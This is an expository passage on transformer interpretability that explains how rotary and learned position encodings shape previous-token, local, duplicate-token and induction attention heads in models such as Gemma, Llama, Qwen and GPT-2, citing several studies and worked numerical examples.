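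This evidence also doesn't show that RoPE alone determines the score, because in many of the heads only the queries or only the keys are close to constant. In Qwen's head 21.15, a previous-token head, the queries are 96 percent in one direction, but the keys are only 71 percent in one direction and take 33 directions to reach 95 percent. If the query is constant and the key varies, $\|k_j^{(l)}\|$ and $\beta_{j,l}$ still change with the token at $j$, and so does the score. Such a head can favor one distance while giving some tokens at that distance more attention than others.

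### The same heads on random tokens

To test how much the tokens matter, Cheng and colleagues ran the heads they had identified on 500 prompts of 6,000 tokens each, drawn uniformly at random from the vocabulary. Most heads kept more than half of their original offset score, and many scored higher. The table gives examples, along with results from a second experiment that left some of the fast pairs unrotated.

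| Head | Offset | Real documents | Random tokens | Some fast pairs unrotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B 0.7 | 1 | 0.904 | 0.999 | 0.043 |
| Llama3-8B 1.20 | 1 | 0.333 | 0.749 | 0.035 |
| Qwen2.5-7B 21.15 | 1 | 0.699 | 0.840 | 0.114 |
| Qwen2.5-7B 1.3 | 2 | 0.297 | 0.327 | 0.137 |
| Qwen2.5-7B 6.15 | 4 | 0.114 | 0.049 | 0.076 |

The heads in the first three rows score higher on random tokens, which suggests that real text contains tokens that draw attention away from the favored distance. Llama's head 1.20 gives the previous token a third of its attention on real documents but three-quarters on random tokens. Qwen's head 6.15 scores less than half as high on random tokens as on real text, so part of its apparent preference for the token four places back may reflect regularities in language.

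Cheng and colleagues conclude that these patterns are intrinsic to the architecture. Attributing them to the trained weights would be more accurate, because other heads in the same models have the same architecture and RoPE frequencies but do not attend at a fixed offset.

### Which frequencies the heads depend on

The last column of the table shows the results of an intervention that tests the cosine formula. Cheng and colleagues divided the 64 frequencies in a head into fast, medium and slow groups and stopped the rotation of six pairs in one group at a time. Stopping six fast pairs reduced the score of Llama's head 1.20 from 0.333 to 0.035. The score was 0.331 when they stopped six medium pairs and 0.341 when they stopped six slow pairs.

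The medium group's small effect is consistent with the worked example, mainly because the slower pair that removed the false peak there would belong to Llama 3's fast group. Llama 3's frequencies run from 1 radian per token down to about 1/500,000. With that spacing, the fast group extends down to about 0.017 radian per token, a full turn every 380 tokens, so it already contains the pairs that would remove false peaks at distances 7 and 14. The medium group separates distances of hundreds or thousands of tokens. The experiment also left most of each group in place, and the remaining pairs could have served the same purpose.

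Some heads don't fit this pattern. Gemma's head 19.13 fell from 0.364 to 0.282 whichever group lost pairs, and each of three other Gemma heads fell by almost the same amount in all three cases. The experiment therefore doesn't show that fast pairs matter most for these four heads. Heads that attend to the current token lost much less when fast pairs stopped rotating. Gemma's head 0.4 fell only from 1.000 to 0.884, probably because the current token started with a large lead over the others.

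*Rotary Outliers and Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models* (Jonasson, 2025) applies a similar analysis to Phi-1, a small Microsoft model. Phi-1 rotates only 16 pairs per head, which makes each pair's contribution easier to see. Jonasson averaged each head's queries and keys over all positions and calculated the cosine for each pair from those averages. In the heads with the longest fast pairs, the average key was about 1 radian ahead of the average query. The fastest pair rotates by 1 radian per token, so a distance of one token closes that gap and the pair contributes most there, as in the worked example.

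### Slow pairs that suppress distant tokens

Jonasson also found a use for slow pairs that the removal experiments may have missed. In one Phi-1 head, the faster pairs together gave the highest scores to the current token and the two before it, but they also produced false peaks almost as high hundreds of tokens further back. A single slow pair, number 12 counted from zero, lowered the scores at those distances, which kept the head from attending to distant tokens at certain intervals.

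A slow pair can suppress distant false peaks while barely changing the pattern nearby. Suppose a pair has $A = 10$ and rotates by 0.001 radian per token. Over 50 tokens its contribution changes by at most half a point, so it adds nearly the same amount to every nearby score, and adding the same amount to all scores doesn't change the softmax output. Over 1,000 tokens the contribution can fall by more than 9 points, enough to make the attention weight at a distant false peak negligible.

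Jonasson calls such pairs rotary offset features. The name refers to the way they shift the score, and they do not make a head attend at a fixed offset. By definition, the pair must contribute less at every later distance, up to the context length $N$, than it does at distance 0. It must therefore rotate by less than a full turn over the context:

$$\theta_l N < 2\pi.$$

Its starting angle must also satisfy a condition. With $\varphi_l$ between 0 and $\pi$, the cosine falls until its angle reaches $\pi$, then rises, and returns to its starting value at $2\pi - \varphi_l$. To stay below that value throughout the context, the pair needs

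$$\varphi_l < \pi - \frac{\theta_l N}{2}.$$

These limits predict where unusually large keys occur. In Phi-1, Llama-2-7B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, fewer than a third of the pairs rotate slowly enough to meet the frequency condition, but these include 92 to 97 percent of the pairs with an average key length above 6. Between 66 and 88 percent of the large pairs also meet the angle condition, and about half of the rest miss it by less than 0.1 radian. The results cover all heads, so they show that the arrangement is common but not how many fixed-offset heads depend on it.

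The same slow pair in Phi-1 also directs attention to two tokens, the end-of-text marker and the first line break. Of more than 800 tokens, only these two had keys that made the pair's contribution positive. As in Gemma's apostrophe head, a slow pair gives the head a default place to attend. An analysis based on the average key would miss these exceptions.

### Offsets other than one

The cosine formula applies to any offset, and Cheng and colleagues found heads above their threshold of 0.1 at every offset from 0 to 4 in all three models. At offset 0, three heads in Gemma and two in Qwen had scores of 1.000. These heads move no information between positions because each token attends only to itself. Barbero and colleagues compare this kind of head to the residual connection and leave open why Gemma learns it.

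Heads for offsets 2 to 4 are much less precise than those for offset 1. The highest scores at offset 2 were 0.302 in Gemma, 0.180 in Llama and 0.297 in Qwen, compared with 0.904, 0.560 and 0.699 at offset 1. The same heads tend to appear at several offsets. Gemma's head 0.1 passed the threshold at offset 1 and scored 0.302 at offset 2, 0.197 at offset 3 and 0.101 at offset 4. It is better described as attending to a short stretch of recent tokens than to the token exactly two places back. Llama's head 0.0 and Qwen's head 1.17 have similar profiles.

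Cheng and colleagues skipped offsets from 5 to 499 because they thought attention there depended too much on the meaning of nearby text to isolate the effect of position. For offsets from 500 to 5,000, they lowered the threshold to 0.001, five times the weight each token would get if a head spread its attention evenly over 5,000 tokens. Many heads in Qwen passed, including head 0.7 at offset 937, head 1.11 at offset 804 and head 2.6 at offset 1,934. A few passed in Llama and none in Gemma. The patterns persisted on random tokens, so repeated passages in the documents did not cause them.

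These heads probably don't serve mainly to retrieve information from so far back. All three Qwen heads just named also pass the 0.1 threshold at offset 1, so they give the previous token on the order of a hundred times as much attention as the distant one. The distant offsets also come in groups, with Qwen's head 0.9, for example, passing at every offset from 912 to 930. A sum of cosines would produce this kind of faint, broad peak wherever its frequencies partly realign, as the two pairs in the worked example do around distance 14. The distant lines in the attention pattern could therefore be side effects of a preference for nearby tokens. Cheng and colleagues show that RoPE can explain the lines, but they don't show that the model uses the information from those distances.

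### Adding a bias for each distance

Some models encode distance by adding a number directly to the attention score instead of rotating queries and keys:

$$\text{score}_{i,j} = q_i \cdot k_j + b(i - j).$$

T5, a family of models that Google released in 2019, learns the values of $b$ separately for each head, with one value for each short distance and shared values for ranges of longer ones. A previous-token head needs only a large $b(1)$. If $b(1)$ were 10 higher than every other value and the queries and keys contributed nothing, the previous token would receive 96 percent of the attention in a prompt of 1,000 tokens. The head does not have to combine frequencies, and there are no false peaks.

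ALiBi, a scheme from 2021, sets $b(\Delta) = -m\Delta$ with a fixed slope $m$ for each head. The bias is highest for the current token, so it can't single out the previous one by itself. A head could lower the current token's score by comparing content, as head 2.2 of GPT-2 small does, which would leave the previous token with the highest score. But the slopes are shallow. With $m = 0.5$, the steepest in the original eight-head version, each token gets 61 percent as much weight as the one after it. Even if the current token received no attention, the previous token would get only about 39 percent of the total in a long prompt. To attend more precisely, a head would need additional score differences from its queries and keys.

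## Separating the effect of position from the effect of content

ALiBi keeps the effect of distance in its own term of the attention score. GPT-2 instead adds position vectors to the token embeddings before any head reads them, so position and content reach the score together. In the first layer, simple algebra separates them again. Let $e_i$ be the token embedding at position $i$, $p_i$ the position vector, and $M = W_Q^{\top} W_K$. Multiplying out the score gives four terms:

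$$\text{score}_{i,j} = \underbrace{p_i^{\top} M p_j}_{\text{position-position}} + \underbrace{p_i^{\top} M e_j}_{\text{position-content}} + \underbrace{e_i^{\top} M p_j}_{\text{content-position}} + \underbrace{e_i^{\top} M e_j}_{\text{content-content}}.$$

The textbook previous-token head needs only the position-position term. A duplicate-token head relies mainly on the content-content term, which can be large when two tokens match. The content-position term lets the current token select a distance, as when the token "2" directs attention two places back. The position-content term lets a token receive more attention from some positions than from others.

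*Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) gives the exact version for GPT-2, which also has biases and layer normalization. The query bias adds two terms, one for the embedding at $j$ and one for the position vector at $j$. The key bias adds the same amount to every score in a row, so it cancels in the softmax. Layer normalization divides each input by a scale that depends on the token and the position together, so even the position-position term changes slightly with the text.

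Kamoda and colleagues found, using only the weights, that the purely positional terms favor nearby tokens regardless of the text. They traced this to two components of the learned position vectors, a wave and a component that acts like ALiBi's linear bias.

### The positional kernel

For a head at position $i$, let $a_{i,j}$ be the sum of the terms that contain $p_j$, and $c_{i,j}$ the sum of those that contain $e_j$. The softmax turns this sum into a product of two weights, rescaled so that the results add up to one:

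$$S_{i,j} = \frac{K_{i,j}\, e^{c_{i,j}}}{\sum_{m \le i} K_{i,m}\, e^{c_{i,m}}}, \qquad K_{i,j} = \frac{e^{a_{i,j}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{a_{i,m}}}.$$

The weights $K$ form the head's positional kernel, which is the attention pattern the head would have if every token it could attend to were the same. The kernel can still depend on the current token, because $a_{i,j}$ includes the content-position term.

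Suppose a head has a kernel centered on the previous token and a content term that favors nouns. In the sentence about Mary and John, the token just before the second "John" is a comma, and the token before that is "store". The invented numbers below show the head's attention.

| | "When" to "the" (1–7) | "store" (8) | comma (9) | "John" (10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.78 | 0.06 |
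| Content score | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Kernel × $e^{\text{content}}$ | 0.06 | 2.01 | 0.78 | 0.06 |
| Attention weight | 0.02 | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.02 |

The content term moves most of the attention from the comma to "store". For "store" to receive more attention than the comma, its content score must be more than ln(0.78/0.10), or about 2.1 points, higher. If "store" were far enough back for its kernel weight to be 0.001, the difference would have to be about 6.7 points, and a content score of 3 would give it only 2 percent of the attention. This head is local but content-gated, meaning that its kernel restricts attention to nearby tokens and the content term determines which of them gets most of it.

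### Sorting the first-layer heads of GPT-2 small

Two posts on an online research forum computed kernels for the 12 heads in the first layer of GPT-2 small. They treat the layer-normalization scale as constant, which is reasonable because it stays between about 0.15 and 0.175. Combining their results gives these groups:

| Group | Heads | Kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Local | 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 | Mostly the last five tokens |
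| Slowly decaying | 0.0, 0.2, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 0.10 | Decays over about 50 tokens |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.5 | Slowly decaying in 0.1, nearly uniform in 0.5 |
| Unclassified | 0.11 | Nearly uniform |

None of these heads attends almost exclusively to the previous token the way head 4.11 does. Heads 0.4 and 0.7 were also the exceptions in the blurring test, which is consistent with their computing local kernels directly from the learned position vectors.

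The kernels also distinguish heads with similar labels. Heads 0.1 and 0.5 both attend to earlier copies of the current token, but 0.1 favors nearby copies while 0.5 treats all distances almost equally. The fuzzy duplicate-token head 0.10 belongs with the heads whose kernels decay slowly, because it spreads its attention fairly evenly when the current token has no earlier copy.

The three local heads depend on content as well as position. Kamoda and colleagues tested how well each head's content-content term picks out pairs of tokens that form a word or phrase, using a ranking measure on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Head 0.7 scored 0.88, the highest in the layer. Head 0.4 scored 0.69 and head 0.3 scored 0.63. For the current token "Jackson", the earlier tokens with the highest content-content terms in head 0.7 include "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael", so within its local kernel this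 head attends more to a first name than to an unrelated word.

In the posts, heads are assigned to groups largely by looking at plots, so the groups are less certain than the algebra. The posts also report that a kernel keeps its general shape when the current token changes, but they support this with examples rather than a measurement across the vocabulary.

### Running a model on position or tokens alone

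Another way to separate the two effects is to remove one from the input. In *The previous token head and the "look-back-two" head*, Farrell did this with a two-layer attention-only model, using sequences of random tokens after a beginning-of-text marker. One run used only the position vectors, another only the token embeddings, and a third both.

With position vectors alone, previous-token head 0.3 gave almost all its attention to the previous token. The current token and the token two places back had the next-highest scores, which were nearly equal. With token embeddings alone, the head gave almost all its attention to the beginning-of-text marker. With both, it divided most of its attention between the marker and the previous token and gave about 0.07 each to the current token and the token two places back.

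Another first-layer head attends mainly to the token two places back, but much less sharply. With position vectors alone, it gave that token 0.59 of its attention, the previous token 0.28 and the token three places back 0.10. Adding the token embeddings flattened the attention pattern further, into something like a weighted average of the last five tokens.

The flattening is surprising if the four terms add up, because the average token-only score was nearly the same at every position apart from the marker, and adding a constant to every score does not change the softmax. Layer normalization is a likely cause. An input with both token and positional parts has a larger norm than one with the positional part alone, so normalizing it shrinks the positional part more. If this halved the positional scores, the attention weights of 0.59, 0.28 and 0.10 would become about 0.48, 0.33 and 0.20, ignoring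 all other tokens. Differences between individual random tokens would also blur the average pattern.

The runs on random sequences show what the position vectors can do alone, but not that content has little effect on a particular text. Averaged over random sequences, a token-only score looks flat across positions even if the head strongly prefers certain tokens, because each token is equally likely to appear at any position.

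Both single-input runs also gave the model inputs of a kind it never received in training, but one odd result has a parallel in normal use. With position vectors alone, head 0.3 failed to attend from position 1 to position 0, where the marker normally is. Farrell then gave the whole model a repeated pair of tokens. When the pair first appeared at positions 1 and 2, the model predicted its second token with an average probability of 0.055. When the pair began at position 0, with no marker, the probability fell to 0.000007. Head 0.3's failure might explain this drop, but so might what the head writes from position 0 or how the later induction head reads it.

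### Later layers and rotary encoding

Past the first layer, the residual stream is no longer the sum of one embedding and one position vector, because earlier layers have added outputs that depend on both. To estimate the positional and content parts, Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, run a model on thousands of texts and average the residual stream at each position. They subtract the overall mean from each average to get the positional part, and treat whatever remains in a given text as content. The same four-term formula then applies at any layer. *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors* (2024) applies this kind of averaging to queries and keys as well.

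In the GPT-2 heads that Song and Zhong plot, the position-position term accounts for attention to neighboring tokens, and the content-content term accounts for attention to identical tokens. In more than 43 percent of GPT-2's heads, the position-position term was highest at the current token for over 80 percent of positions. Neighboring tokens have similar positional parts, so tokens near the current one also score high. This explains a general tendency to attend to recent text, but a previous-token head also needs a feature such as the dip at the current token in head 2.2.

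Song and Zhong also found that the positional part and the average content of a text are nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine of about 0.05 in GPT-2. They suggest that this keeps the two mixed terms small. However, $M$ can turn a position vector toward a content direction perpendicular to it, so the argument also depends on the head's weights, which they found suitable in most heads but not all. Averaging over texts also misses positional information that varies between texts, such as the number of the current sentence.

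One of the forum posts used average keys from about 500 text samples to estimate kernels throughout GPT-2 small. It summarizes each kernel by an effective number of tokens,

$$\frac{1}{\sum_j K_{i,j}^2},$$

which is 100 for a kernel spread evenly over 100 tokens and about 1.6 for the one in the example. Local kernels were most common around layers 2 to 4. The known induction heads 5.0, 5.1 and 5.5 had nearly uniform ones, as expected of heads that match content at any distance.

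Averaging the residual stream works poorly for models with RoPE, because RoPE never adds a position vector to it. On the same collection of web text, the positional part measured 0.84 relative to the whole centered residual stream in GPT-2, but only 0.14 in Llama 2. Most of Llama 2's positional information enters later, when RoPE rotates the queries and keys.

RoPE also multiplies the effects of position and content within each rotating pair, because the factor $A$ that scales each cosine depends on the tokens. In the earlier example of a pair that rotates 1 radian per token, the previous token scored $0.46A$ higher than its neighbors. If $A$ is 10 for some tokens and 2 for others, the same difference in distance changes the score by 4.6 for the first group and 0.9 for the second. A single kernel describes such a head well only if its queries and keys hardly vary, as in the near rank-one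 heads of Gemma 7B.

### Swapping content between positions

In *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025) test how attention scores change when tokens are rearranged, rather than splitting vectors. They call a head positional on a given input if rearranging the earlier tokens leaves the score at each position unchanged, and symbolic if each score moves with its token.

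A head can be both positional and symbolic only if its scores are all equal. Take two earlier positions, $j$ and $k$. If the head is positional, putting token $k$ at position $j$ doesn't change the score at $j$. If the head is also symbolic, moving token $k$ back to position $k$ doesn't change its score either, so the original scores at $j$ and $k$ must be the same. Urrutia and colleagues also prove a version for heads that only roughly fit the two definitions. In that version, the variance of the scores is at most the average squared error of the positional rule plus that of the symbolic rule.

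To measure this in practice, they divide a prompt into blocks and record the average attention to each block. They then swap two blocks and compare the pair of averages before and after:

$$\text{positional} = \cos\big((d_i', d_j'),\, (d_i, d_j)\big), \qquad \text{symbolic} = \cos\big((d_i', d_j'),\, (d_j, d_i)\big).$$

Here $d$ is the average before the swap and $d'$ is the average at the same place afterward. The final scores are weighted means over many swaps, with more weight on pairs whose averages differed most. If the averages are 0.06 and 0.01 both before and after the swap, the positional score is 1 and the symbolic score is 0.32. If both averages become 0.035 after the swap, each score is 0.81. Two high scores can therefore come from either a mixture of the two behaviors or uniform attention.

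The main test used Gemma-2-2B and prompts with 256 sentences such as "Alice likes the color Red", followed by a question about one person. Early-layer heads tended to be positional and later-layer heads symbolic. Within heads, slowly rotating RoPE dimension pairs behaved symbolically and moderately fast ones positionally, while the fastest often scored high on both measures. Urrutia and colleagues report similar analyses for two Llama 3.2 and two Qwen2 models. Symbolic behavior dominated when the answer was in the first sentence, and positional behavior increased as the answer moved toward the end.

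These scores provide little evidence about previous-token heads. Urrutia and colleagues measured attention only from the last token of the prompt, and the token before it was never in a swapped block. A head that gave 99 percent of its attention to the previous token would get a score based on the remaining 1 percent, because cosine similarity ignores the total amount of attention. Averaging over blocks probably also explains why the fastest pairs looked uniform. Those pairs complete a turn in about six tokens, roughly the length of one sentence in the prompt, so their peaks and troughs largely cancel within a block.

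The same study shows in theory how a RoPE head can combine the two behaviors. In one task, a symbol appears twice and the head must find the later copy. This requires both matching the symbol and telling the copies apart by position, so neither a purely symbolic nor a purely positional head can do it. A head can do both with two pairs of dimensions, using an unrotated pair to match content and a slowly rotating pair to give more weight to recent tokens. The two effects add up, as they do in GPT-2. Head 0.1 of GPT-2 small, which attends more to nearby copies, has the same general form.

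In *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026) used a version of the test that swaps single tokens. They trained 12-layer models with one RoPE head per layer on two tasks with 17-token inputs. In one task, a number specifies how many places the model has to jump back. In the other, the model has to follow matching letters. The positional and symbolic scores both started high in every head because attention was nearly uniform. By the time accuracy peaked, the heads had become clearly positional or clearly symbolic. The number task produced both types of head, while the letter task produced only symbolic ones.

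The positional heads in the number task rotate their queries by an amount that depends on the current number, so a "2" attends two places back and a "4" attends four. They count as positional because the test rearranges only the tokens that receive attention and keeps the current token the same. A high positional score therefore doesn't show that a head has a fixed offset.

The number model barely worked on inputs longer than those in training, while the letter model stayed above 90 percent accuracy up to a length of 850. Urrutia and colleagues relate this to a limit on heads that use a single RoPE pair with vectors of length one. In such a head, the two highest scores can differ by at most $2\pi^2/n^2$ for an input of $n$ tokens, which is 0.068 at 17 tokens and 0.002 at 100. Real previous-token heads can exceed this limit by combining pairs and using longer vectors.

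### Which heads come close to pure position

Of the heads measured so far, head 0.7 of Gemma 7B shows the strongest evidence of being almost purely positional. Its queries and keys hardly vary, and it scores high on both real documents and random tokens. Llama's head 1.20 is local but far more sensitive to content, and Gemma's apostrophe head is an extreme case of content gating.

In GPT-2 small, the local first-layer heads are content-gated. Heads 2.2, 3.3 and 4.11 also depend on content, but through their sensitivity to repeated tokens.

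A high score on random tokens does not show that a head is purely positional. If the current token is "Jackson", the chance that a random token before it is one of five suitable first names is about 1 in 10,000. The test would therefore detect almost none of the preference for familiar pairs in GPT-2's head 0.7, and would mostly measure the head's positional kernel. Swapping single tokens in real text, including the previous token, would reveal such a preference directly. So far, Urrutia and colleagues have applied that version of their test only to small models trained on artificial tasks.

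## How duplicate-token heads find repeated tokens and what they write

A duplicate-token head needs a content-content term that is much larger for two identical tokens than for two different ones. This happens if its query and key matrices map each token's embedding to similar vectors, so that $W_Q e \approx W_K e$. Olsson and colleagues call this kind of matrix "same-matching". The table shows invented scores for three tokens. Each row is the current token, and each column is a token that could receive attention.

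| | "John" | "went" | "store" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "John" | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| "went" | 1 | 8 | −1 |
| "store" | 0 | −1 | 8 |

Suppose every mismatch scores 0. At the second "John" in the sentence about Mary and John, both copies of the name score 8 and the other eight tokens score 0, so each copy gets 49.9 percent of the attention. At the first "John", only the current token matches, and it gets 99.9 percent. When there is no earlier copy, a duplicate-token head attends to the current token, because the causal mask lets a position attend to itself and every token matches itself.

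A head that treats all copies of a token alike, including the current one, therefore can't get a duplicate score above 0.5 on the random-token test, where each token in the second half has one earlier copy. A higher score requires something that favors the earlier copy over the current token.

GPT-2 small has about 50,000 tokens but only 64 entries in each query and key, so the scores for mismatched tokens can't all be exactly zero, but they only need to be much lower than the score for a match. Random vectors with 64 entries typically have a cosine within about 0.125 of zero, so if a match scores 20, most mismatches score between −2.5 and 2.5. Real embeddings are less evenly spread than random vectors, and some tokens also match other tokens. The forum post *Duplicate token neurons in the first layer of GPT-2* reports that head 0.5 seems to group the period, the comma and "and" together.

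McCormick (2025) describes first-layer heads that fit this account. In these heads, a token's key closely resembles the token itself, so the token attends to itself and later copies attend back to it.

Some heads attend to earlier copies of a token without being duplicate-token heads. Head 10.7 of GPT-2 small attends to earlier copies of the token that the model is about to predict, which may differ from the current token. The two behaviors are easy to confuse because GPT-2 uses the same vectors to represent input tokens and to predict output tokens. *Copy Suppression* (2023) distinguishes them by checking how highly each token's attention score with itself ranks among its scores with all tokens. The ranks differed clearly depending on whether the query represented the predicted token or the current one, so head 10.7 does not simply match identical tokens.

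### Duplicate-token heads in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues first identified heads 0.1 and 3.0 by their effect on later heads in the name-completion task. On repeated random tokens, both ranked among the model's top three heads by duplicate score. The third is probably 0.5, which Yamagiwa and colleagues later found to have the highest score. Head 0.5 was not among the heads that Wang and colleagues found to affect name completion, so a high score evidently doesn't guarantee that a head matters for a given task.

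Head 0.10 attends to earlier copies of names in ordinary text, but it failed the random-token test. It may match names but not most other tokens, or the copies in the test may be too far away. According to the forum post, 0.10 gives about a quarter of its attention to repeated tokens, and this share falls exponentially with distance. Every copy in the random-token test is 100 places back, whereas the two copies of "John" in the example are six places apart. If the weight falls by a factor of $e$ every 50 tokens, roughly the scale of this head's positional kernel, a copy six places back keeps 89 percent of its weight and a copy 100 places back keeps 14 percent.

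The evidence that head 0.10 favors names comes from looking at individual attention patterns, so distance could still be the explanation. Repeating a random sequence of ten tokens instead of 100 would help separate the two explanations.

Identity matching does not depend on a word's role in the sentence. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-2 small on prompts that repeat both names, inserting "Mary was happy" before the clause in which John gives someone a drink. Heads 0.1 and 0.10 attended equally to the earlier copies of both names. Head 3.0 also treated them about equally in the full model. It favored John only when they kept the known circuit and replaced the rest of the model's activity with averages, which removed the input that 3.0 normally receives at the second "Mary".

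Another forum post, *GPT-2's IOI behavior is defined where the paper's algorithm*, compared 128 pairs of prompts that differed only in a place name, such as "Mary Park" and "Cedar Park". At the second "Mary", the duplicate-token heads gave the first "Mary" an average of 0.53 to 0.57 of their attention, compared with at most about 0.001 in the control prompts. The averages are above one half, so these heads must attend slightly more to the earlier copy than to the current token.

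Yet the extra "Mary" hardly changed the output. The model preferred the right name in 94.5 percent of the test prompts and 95.4 percent of the controls. A duplicate-token head can therefore detect a repeated name without causing the model to avoid it.

### How a first-layer head can signal a repeat

It is not obvious what a duplicate-token head in the first layer contributes. Suppose the same token, with embedding $e$, occurs at positions $a$ and $i$. A head at position $i$ gives a share $w$ of its attention to the earlier copy and the rest to the current token. Leaving out layer normalization, it writes

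$$W_O W_V \big( e + w\,p_a + (1 - w)\,p_i \big).$$

The token part is the same for every value of $w$, so attending to the earlier copy adds no information about the token. A head that attended only to the current position would write the same token content.

The positional part does change. In an example from *Duplicate token neurons in the first layer of GPT-2*, a token occurs at positions 200 and 500, and head 0.5 divides its attention equally between them, so it writes the average of the two position vectors. If a later component reads position on a linear scale, it would get the same reading from this average as from a token that occurs only once, at position 350.

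A component can resolve this ambiguity if it also receives the current position from elsewhere. Subtracting the head's average position from the current one gives

$$i - \big( w\,a + (1 - w)\,i \big) = w\,(i - a).$$

The result is zero for a token with no earlier copy and 150 in the example.

According to the post, neuron 1168 in the first layer's MLP, which processes each position separately, does approximately this calculation. Head 0.5 contributes less to the neuron at later positions. Most other first-layer heads attend to recent tokens, so their output depends mainly on the current position, and together they cancel this decrease. After the first 200 tokens, the total positional contribution for a token without an earlier copy stays around −0.2. A repeated token adds about 1.0 if its copies are an average of 100 places away. This average includes the current token, at distance zero,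 so a single earlier copy would be 200 places back.

As expected, the neuron tends to respond to words that recur about once a paragraph and not to common words that recur every few tokens. The analysis treats layer normalization as linear, and it does not examine how the token's own embedding affects the neuron or whether later layers use its output.

The calculation also shows how an ablation experiment could miss part of the mechanism. If we replace each head's output with its average at the same position, the heads that supply the current position still provide the same positional information, so replacing their outputs has little effect on the neuron. We would credit head 0.5 with detecting the repeat and overlook the heads that make its output interpretable.

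A head could also signal a repeat by changing the total attention it gives to matching tokens. Suppose that, before the softmax normalizes the weights, all the mismatched tokens together have as much weight as one match. The current token then gets 50 percent of the attention if it has no earlier copy. With one earlier copy, the two matches get 67 percent in total, and with two earlier copies, the three get 75 percent. With each additional copy, the output contains more of the token's embedding and less of everything else.

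This signal is weak in a sharp head. With a match score of 8, as in the table, one earlier copy at position 10 raises the total attention on matching tokens only from 99.7 to 99.9 percent. A fuzzy head like 0.10 could give a stronger signal than head 0.5, although there appears to be no test of whether GPT-2 small uses it.

In a model with RoPE, the positional signal isn't available because the first layer's value vectors contain no position vectors. A first-layer head that attends only to matching tokens therefore writes the same vector whether or not the token is repeated. To signal a repeat, the head has to shift attention from other tokens to the matching ones.

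### What later duplicate-token heads write

By the time head 3.0 reads the residual stream, the stream differs between the two copies of a token. Earlier heads may have added information about "and" to the first "John" and about the comma to the second. Head 3.0 can gather information about the context of the first "John" by attending to it. However, these additions also make matching harder, because the query and key must depend on parts of the residual stream that still identify the token.

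Wang and colleagues hypothesized that duplicate-token heads write the position of the earlier copy. To test this, they replaced the outputs of the duplicate-token and induction heads with outputs from other sentences. When the names in those sentences were in different positions, the model's preference for the right name fell at least 88 percent as much as it did when they altered the later heads that read this information. When the names were different but in the same positions, the effect was less than 8 percent as large. So in this task, the two groups of heads mainly pass on where the earlier copy is, not which name it is. The test doesn't separate the contributions of the two groups.

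The positional information is probably relative. Wang and colleagues replaced the later heads' outputs with those from sentences that had a longer beginning but the same distance between the two copies. The score difference between the names barely changed, from 3.56 to 3.57. This is consistent with a signal like $w(i - a)$, which depends only on distance when $w$ is fixed.

They did not examine the weights directly, and they list this as a missing check for both the identity matching and the copying of positions. The forum post on duplicate-token neurons partly supplies this check for the first layer. *Weights Read and Write Features* breaks head 3.0's weight matrices into simple components that each read one direction in the model's activations and write another. It identifies a component of the head's output matrix that responds to duplicated names and feeds head 8.6. *Talking Heads* (2024)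 describes a similar connection from 3.0 to 7.9.

The signal that a word is repeated can have opposite effects on the output. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) compares two tasks in which the model detects a repeated word. Later heads use the repeat to choose which word to copy in one task and which name to ignore in the other.

### The difference from induction heads

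An induction head also matches tokens by identity, but it compares the current token with the token before each position it could attend to. If $t_j$ is the token at position $j$, the two kinds of head give high scores under different conditions:

$$\text{duplicate-token head: } t_j = t_i, \qquad \text{induction head: } t_{j-1} = t_i.$$

At the second "John" in the example, a duplicate-token head attends to the first "John" and an induction head attends to "went". The induction head usually needs a previous-token head in an earlier layer to write information about "John" at the position of "went". A duplicate-token head can compare embeddings directly, so it can occur in the first layer.

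Olsson and colleagues measure identity matching in induction heads by tracing how these heads read the output of earlier previous-token heads. This gives a token-by-token matrix like the one in the table, and they check whether its eigenvalues are mostly large and positive. A matrix's eigenvalues add up to the sum of its diagonal entries, so large positive eigenvalues mean tokens match themselves on average.

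On the repeated sequences of 100 random tokens, a duplicate-token head attends 100 places back, to the earlier copy of the current token. An induction head attends 99 places back, to the token that followed that copy. That token is useful for predicting the continuation and usually differs from the current one, so the induction head adds new token information, which a duplicate-token head in the first layer cannot do.

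### Long runs of one token

Language models asked to repeat a single word many times sometimes start producing unrelated text. In *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trace this to how models identify the first token of a sequence. They studied four models from 2023 and 2024, all of which use RoPE.

The first-layer heads involved are nearly the opposite of duplicate-token heads. In LLaMA-2, they attend mainly to tokens other than the current one. The causal mask lets the first token attend only to itself, so the heads' output there differs from their output at later positions and marks the token as the first. A few neurons in an early layer then respond to this mark and greatly increase the size of the token's residual stream, so later heads give it a large share of their attention.

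In the first layer, attending to a run of identical tokens gives the same output as attending to just one of them. RoPE leaves the value vectors unchanged, so every token in the run has the same value vector, and averaging them gives that vector.

Other tokens before the run delay this effect but don't prevent it. If there are five of them and a head scores each one 5 points higher than the repeated token, together they receive 88 percent of the attention after 100 repeats, 43 percent after 1,000 and 7 percent after 10,000. Yona and colleagues prove that as the run gets longer, the representation of its last token approaches that of the same token on its own. Their proof covers position encodings that act only on queries and keys, so it does not apply to GPT-2's learned position vectors.

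The number of repeats needed varies widely between models:

| Model | Repeats needed | Layer | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-1-7B | 450 | 2 | 7003 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 1,000 | 1 | 7890, 10411 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 4,000 | 1 | 198, 2427 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 1,200 | 1 | 7310, 8572 |

Setting these neurons to zero reduced the size of the residual stream at both the first token and the repeated tokens, so the same neurons are responsible for both. But the first token's large residual stream is useful for ordinary text, so Yona and colleagues tried a narrower intervention. It leaves each neuron's activation unchanged at the first token and replaces its activation at every later position with the one from the second token.

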